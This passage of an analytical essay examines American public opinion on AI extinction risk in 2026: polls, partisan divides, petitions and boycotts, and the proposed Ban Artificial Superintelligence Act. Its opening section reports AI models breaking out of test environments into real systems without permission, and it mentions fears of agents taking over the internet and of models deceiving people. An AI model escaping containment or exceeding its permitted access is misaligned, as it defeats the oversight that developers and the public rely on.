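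*AI scares and changing public beliefs* welcomed the prospect of alarming incidents because they might change people's minds, but warned of a split like the one over climate change. As the evidence for human-caused warming grew and experts came to agree, about half of the American public became more sceptical. The post attributes this to people finding it easier to believe what those around them believe. AI risk did not yet divide people by party, so there was still time to avoid such a split.

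### The warnings of September 2026

The alarm began in the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. According to PBS, both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards.

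The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Anthropic called in early June for companies to slow or suspend development, and that Altman said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In early August, the article adds, the government set up a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release, but did not make clear what it would involve.

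When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" within the decade. On 12 September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. He worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Altman and Musk agreed with him. President Trump replied the next day that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that "won't happen".

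Fortune (2026) counted at least four similar warnings since 2023 from people more senior than Coxon. But his post got more than 150 million views within days, and it was hard to dismiss as a sales pitch because, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, he had left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares. Key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, identifies as the difference from earlier resignations.

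This was closer to a fire alarm than Yudkowsky had thought possible, because nobody needed to feel foolish for being afraid after the heads of three AI companies had called for a slowdown. But people who hear a fire alarm know to leave the building, and this warning came with no such instruction. A reporter for Fortune (2026) wrote that it left the public anxious and "unsure what to do next". Meanwhile, the president was telling people to ignore the signs of danger.

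Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman said he would do something similar. Anthropic announced in October that six staff of the evaluator METR had such access, and OpenAI agreed terms with four outside groups in November. Both companies kept releasing more powerful models.

### What the polls asked

Public First, a London polling firm with the same name as the super PAC network, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll on 8 October. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes an earlier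 poll of 3,008 registered voters, which ended on 3 June, before the summer's incidents.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, June | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Politico, September | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Politico, September | Pause development because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
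| Quinnipiac, September | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac, September | What should US companies do about the pace of development? (four options) | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, October | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

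The share of people who fear extinction depends heavily on the question. In September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that it would destroy humanity. Only 37% called that risk significant or almost certain. Fewer people, 27%, thought extinction likely in June, perhaps partly because the worst news had yet to come.

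Most of this fear also predated September. In 2023, 76% of American voters already thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to a rapid one. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The warnings probably made existing fears stronger and more respectable, but created fewer new ones than the headlines suggested.

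People also want milder measures than their fear of extinction might suggest. In the Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% chose pausing over continuing. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, that was the most popular answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but want to slow development rather than stop it.

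The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that studies public attitudes to AI, had earlier found that concern about loss of control had fallen. The simplest explanation for the conflict is that AI agents had not yet broken into other companies' computers. Another is that loss of control can drop in a ranking of worries when fears about jobs or scams grow faster, even if nobody fears it less than before. When Quinnipiac asked people which of two threats worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

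### What people did about it

No pollster seems to have asked a representative sample of Americans whether they have written to a legislator, signed a petition or stopped using an AI product since September. The evidence about action is therefore incomplete, but it suggests that far fewer people acted than were afraid.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it, collected more than 100,000 signatures. The institute's better-known letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause, had collected more than 30,000. About 170 million American adults now see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Even if all the signers of the 2025 statement were American, there would be fewer than one signer for every thousand of these adults.

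But more than a quarter of the people in Social Change Lab's British trial signed a petition when researchers showed them one. So the number of signatures may be small mainly because nobody asked most people to sign. If so, someone who asks ten friends to sign might gain two or three signatures, though three more names add little to a petition that already has 100,000.

The petition by AI company staff was a hundred times smaller but probably mattered more. Its signatories know the technology, their employers depend on them, and a government can't easily call them uninformed. A member of the public can't sign as an insider, but can ask any friends who work at AI companies whether they have signed.

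The largest boycott, QuitGPT, had little to do with the risk of extinction. The campaign asked people in early 2026 to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, at first because of Brockman's political donations. Many more people left after OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. On one day that weekend, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at about four times the previous day's rate, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps.

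That boycott got attention quickly because switching is easy, but easy switching also meant it did little about AI risk. Customers who move from one leading AI company to another may reward the one they trust more, but they don't slow down the industry. If a million people instead cancelled $20 monthly subscriptions and bought nothing in their place, the company would lose $240 million a year. The data centres cancelled early in 2026 would have cost roughly $12 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, $240 million pays for 20 megawatts, or 20 watts per person who cancels. The country adds that much capacity in about ten hours. A boycott could do more if it frightened investors or made a company's own staff uneasy, but it would then be working as a protest, which needs publicity more than lost sales.

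Most people have kept using AI. The share of Americans who had never used an AI tool fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026, according to TechSpot. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a chatbot benefits the person using it and one more user adds almost nothing to the danger.

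The rational-voter argument predicts this gap between belief and action, and Jain's poll gives it further support. Of the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, only about one in 14 (about 2% of all voters) ranked AI among their top two issues, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. Allowing for rounding, expecting AI to wipe out humanity made almost no difference to whether people treated it as a leading political issue.

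Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, gave the AP much the same reasoning. He could picture self-driving trucks taking his job and mentioned the killer robots in the *Terminator* films, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

The argument is weaker at explaining what people believe. It implied that most people would ignore the danger, and they haven't. Its supporters can reply that beliefs follow social pressure, and that fearing AI no longer makes anyone look unhinged. That is plausible, but an argument that fits both indifference and alarm doesn't predict much about opinion. The argument is stronger in claiming that people won't study a problem they can't influence. Rutgers found a gap between what people know about AI and what they think they know, which fits that claim. So do the residents who fought data centres. They sat through township meetings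 and read zoning rules because a few hundred of them could decide the result.

The argument also assumes that people mainly consider the benefit to themselves. Someone who cares about everyone else can have good reason to act on a very small chance of making a difference, as Parfit showed for voting. The chance is also often larger than people think. Theusch, for example, has a representative in Congress whose staff would count his call.

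### Whether the parties have divided

Polls taken from August to October 2026 show the parties differing more on how serious the danger is than on whether to regulate AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found the widest clear gap. The Politico figures compare people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with those who voted for Donald Trump.

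| Answer | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| Pause development (Politico) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Regulate AI strictly (Rutgers) | 62% | 57% | 5 |

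In 2023, 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought that AI could threaten the human race. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) still called partisan differences negligible. The institute campaigns for regulation and has an interest in showing that both parties want it, but the Rutgers result supports its finding.

These polls used different questions, so they can't show exactly how fast a gap has opened. Rutgers has better evidence of change because it repeated a question. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Confidence across the whole public had barely changed.

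Trump succeeded Biden between those two surveys, so some people's answers may reflect how much they trust whoever is in charge of AI policy. If so, the gap could reverse again after 2028. It could also harden, as the climate gap did, if Republican politicians keep saying that the fears are exaggerated.

So far this looks like the beginning of a partisan division over AI, much smaller than the one over climate change. Most Trump voters see at least a moderate risk that AI will cause human extinction, although Trump dismisses it. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Trump voters are also as likely as Harris voters to be almost certain that AI could wipe everyone out. The parties disagree about whether climate change is a serious problem at all.

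Campaigners can choose who speaks and what they ask for, though they can't control what a president says. Mandatory safety standards are the least risky request. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Asking for a pause is riskier, because 40% of Trump voters would rather development continued.

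### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, two weeks after Coxon's resignation. The bill came soon after a scare and has little chance of passing, so it is the kind of symbolic response that people had predicted.

In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose four main measures:

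- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules and begun to review models
- powers for that agency to monitor models, have dangerous abilities removed and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence
- up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies

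The government would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence and use export controls to stop other countries from building it. AI companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it.

The bill's provisions are substantive, because they would limit both what AI systems can do and where companies may deploy them. Its weak point is its definition of superintelligence. According to the summary, a system counts if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", if a developer could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

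Existing models may already meet the first test. They match or beat most people at writing software, translating, solving mathematics problems and answering expert questions, which is arguably a broad range of tasks. Whether they meet the test depends largely on whom the law compares them with, because a model that outperforms the average adult may still fall short of the best specialist in each field. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the threshold as exceeding human ability, which is stricter than matching it.

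The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Researchers have got existing models to deceive people in laboratory tests, so this ban could apply to them.

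Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. But if its wording covers products people use every day, the agency would have to order them destroyed or interpret the bill more narrowly, and AI companies would fight either decision in court. Congress could avoid this by specifying pass-or-fail tests for models. That would take more technical work, and developers might train models to stay just below the limit.

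The bill's chances were poor when Sanders and Casar introduced it in a Republican Congress, and it will have to be reintroduced after that Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each house, which is 290 votes in the House if every member votes. Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024 and have gained more than 40, so they would need every Democrat and perhaps 30 to 35 Republicans there.

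They can't count on all their own members. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wants to "pump the brakes" until there are mandatory safeguards and testing. Another Democrat, Ro Khanna, called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but didn't endorse the ban, and asked for "a more measured approach".

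Failed bills sometimes lead to laws. The Senate narrowly defeated a plan for government health insurance for the elderly in 1962, and Congress created Medicare three years later, after a Democratic landslide. California's SB 1047 failed in 2024, and SB 53 passed a year later. Even when a bill fails, its supporters have had to write down exactly what they want, and opponents have had a chance to find the faults. The bill can also make a smaller measure look moderate, and it gives constituents something definite to ask their representatives to support.

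These successes are a biased sample, because people remember the failed bills that came back as laws. Congress passes only a few per cent of the bills its members introduce, and most of the rest have no visible effect. Medicare also needed a change in who held power, and a ban before 2029 would too. Meanwhile, the bill could do harm by making superintelligence look like a left-wing concern, since Sanders is the country's best-known socialist and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

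However, Sanders attended a conference on AI in September alongside Republicans, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Several employees of leading AI companies also endorsed the bill. A Republican co-sponsor would do more for its chances than dozens more Democrats. A constituent who likes the ban could ask for a clearer definition and a Republican co-sponsor when the sponsors reintroduce it.

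### Whether regulation came by default

The hopeful forecast of 2023 was right that the public would want strict rules and that fear of losing control would grow as AI improved. But it was too optimistic about the federal government. One of the main signs it relied on was Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. His government set up a review of new models in August 2026, but it is voluntary. The forecast still has until 2035 to come true.

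States have done more. California has SB 53 and New York has the RAISE Act, though neither prescribes tests for deception. Within weeks of Coxon's resignation, Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his own plan. Both men may run for president in 2028 and evidently thought that acting on AI would help them, even though few voters rank it as their top issue. The European Union has binding rules for the most powerful models.

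Wiener and Bores wrote the Californian and New York laws with help from groups that worry about catastrophe, and industry lobbyists fought them. Without those groups, the two states might have passed weaker laws or none. The forecast's advice to work on the quality of regulation still looks sound, because the public already supports regulation and the Sanders–Casar bill shows how much can depend on a definition. But public support has not been enough to produce a federal law, so people who simply want one still have plenty to do.

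Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction has come true only in part. The public disapproves of AI, but Congress has not rushed through an unworkable law. Public views are also steadier than they would be in a panic, since large majorities already wanted slow and careful development in 2025. When asked what to do, more people choose slowing AI down than stopping it, and far more choose safety standards than either.

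The wave of local bans on data centres comes closest to his forecast, and it will do little to stop an AI system from escaping control. But most people who voted for the bans had other worries, and for them the vote was neither panicky nor symbolic.
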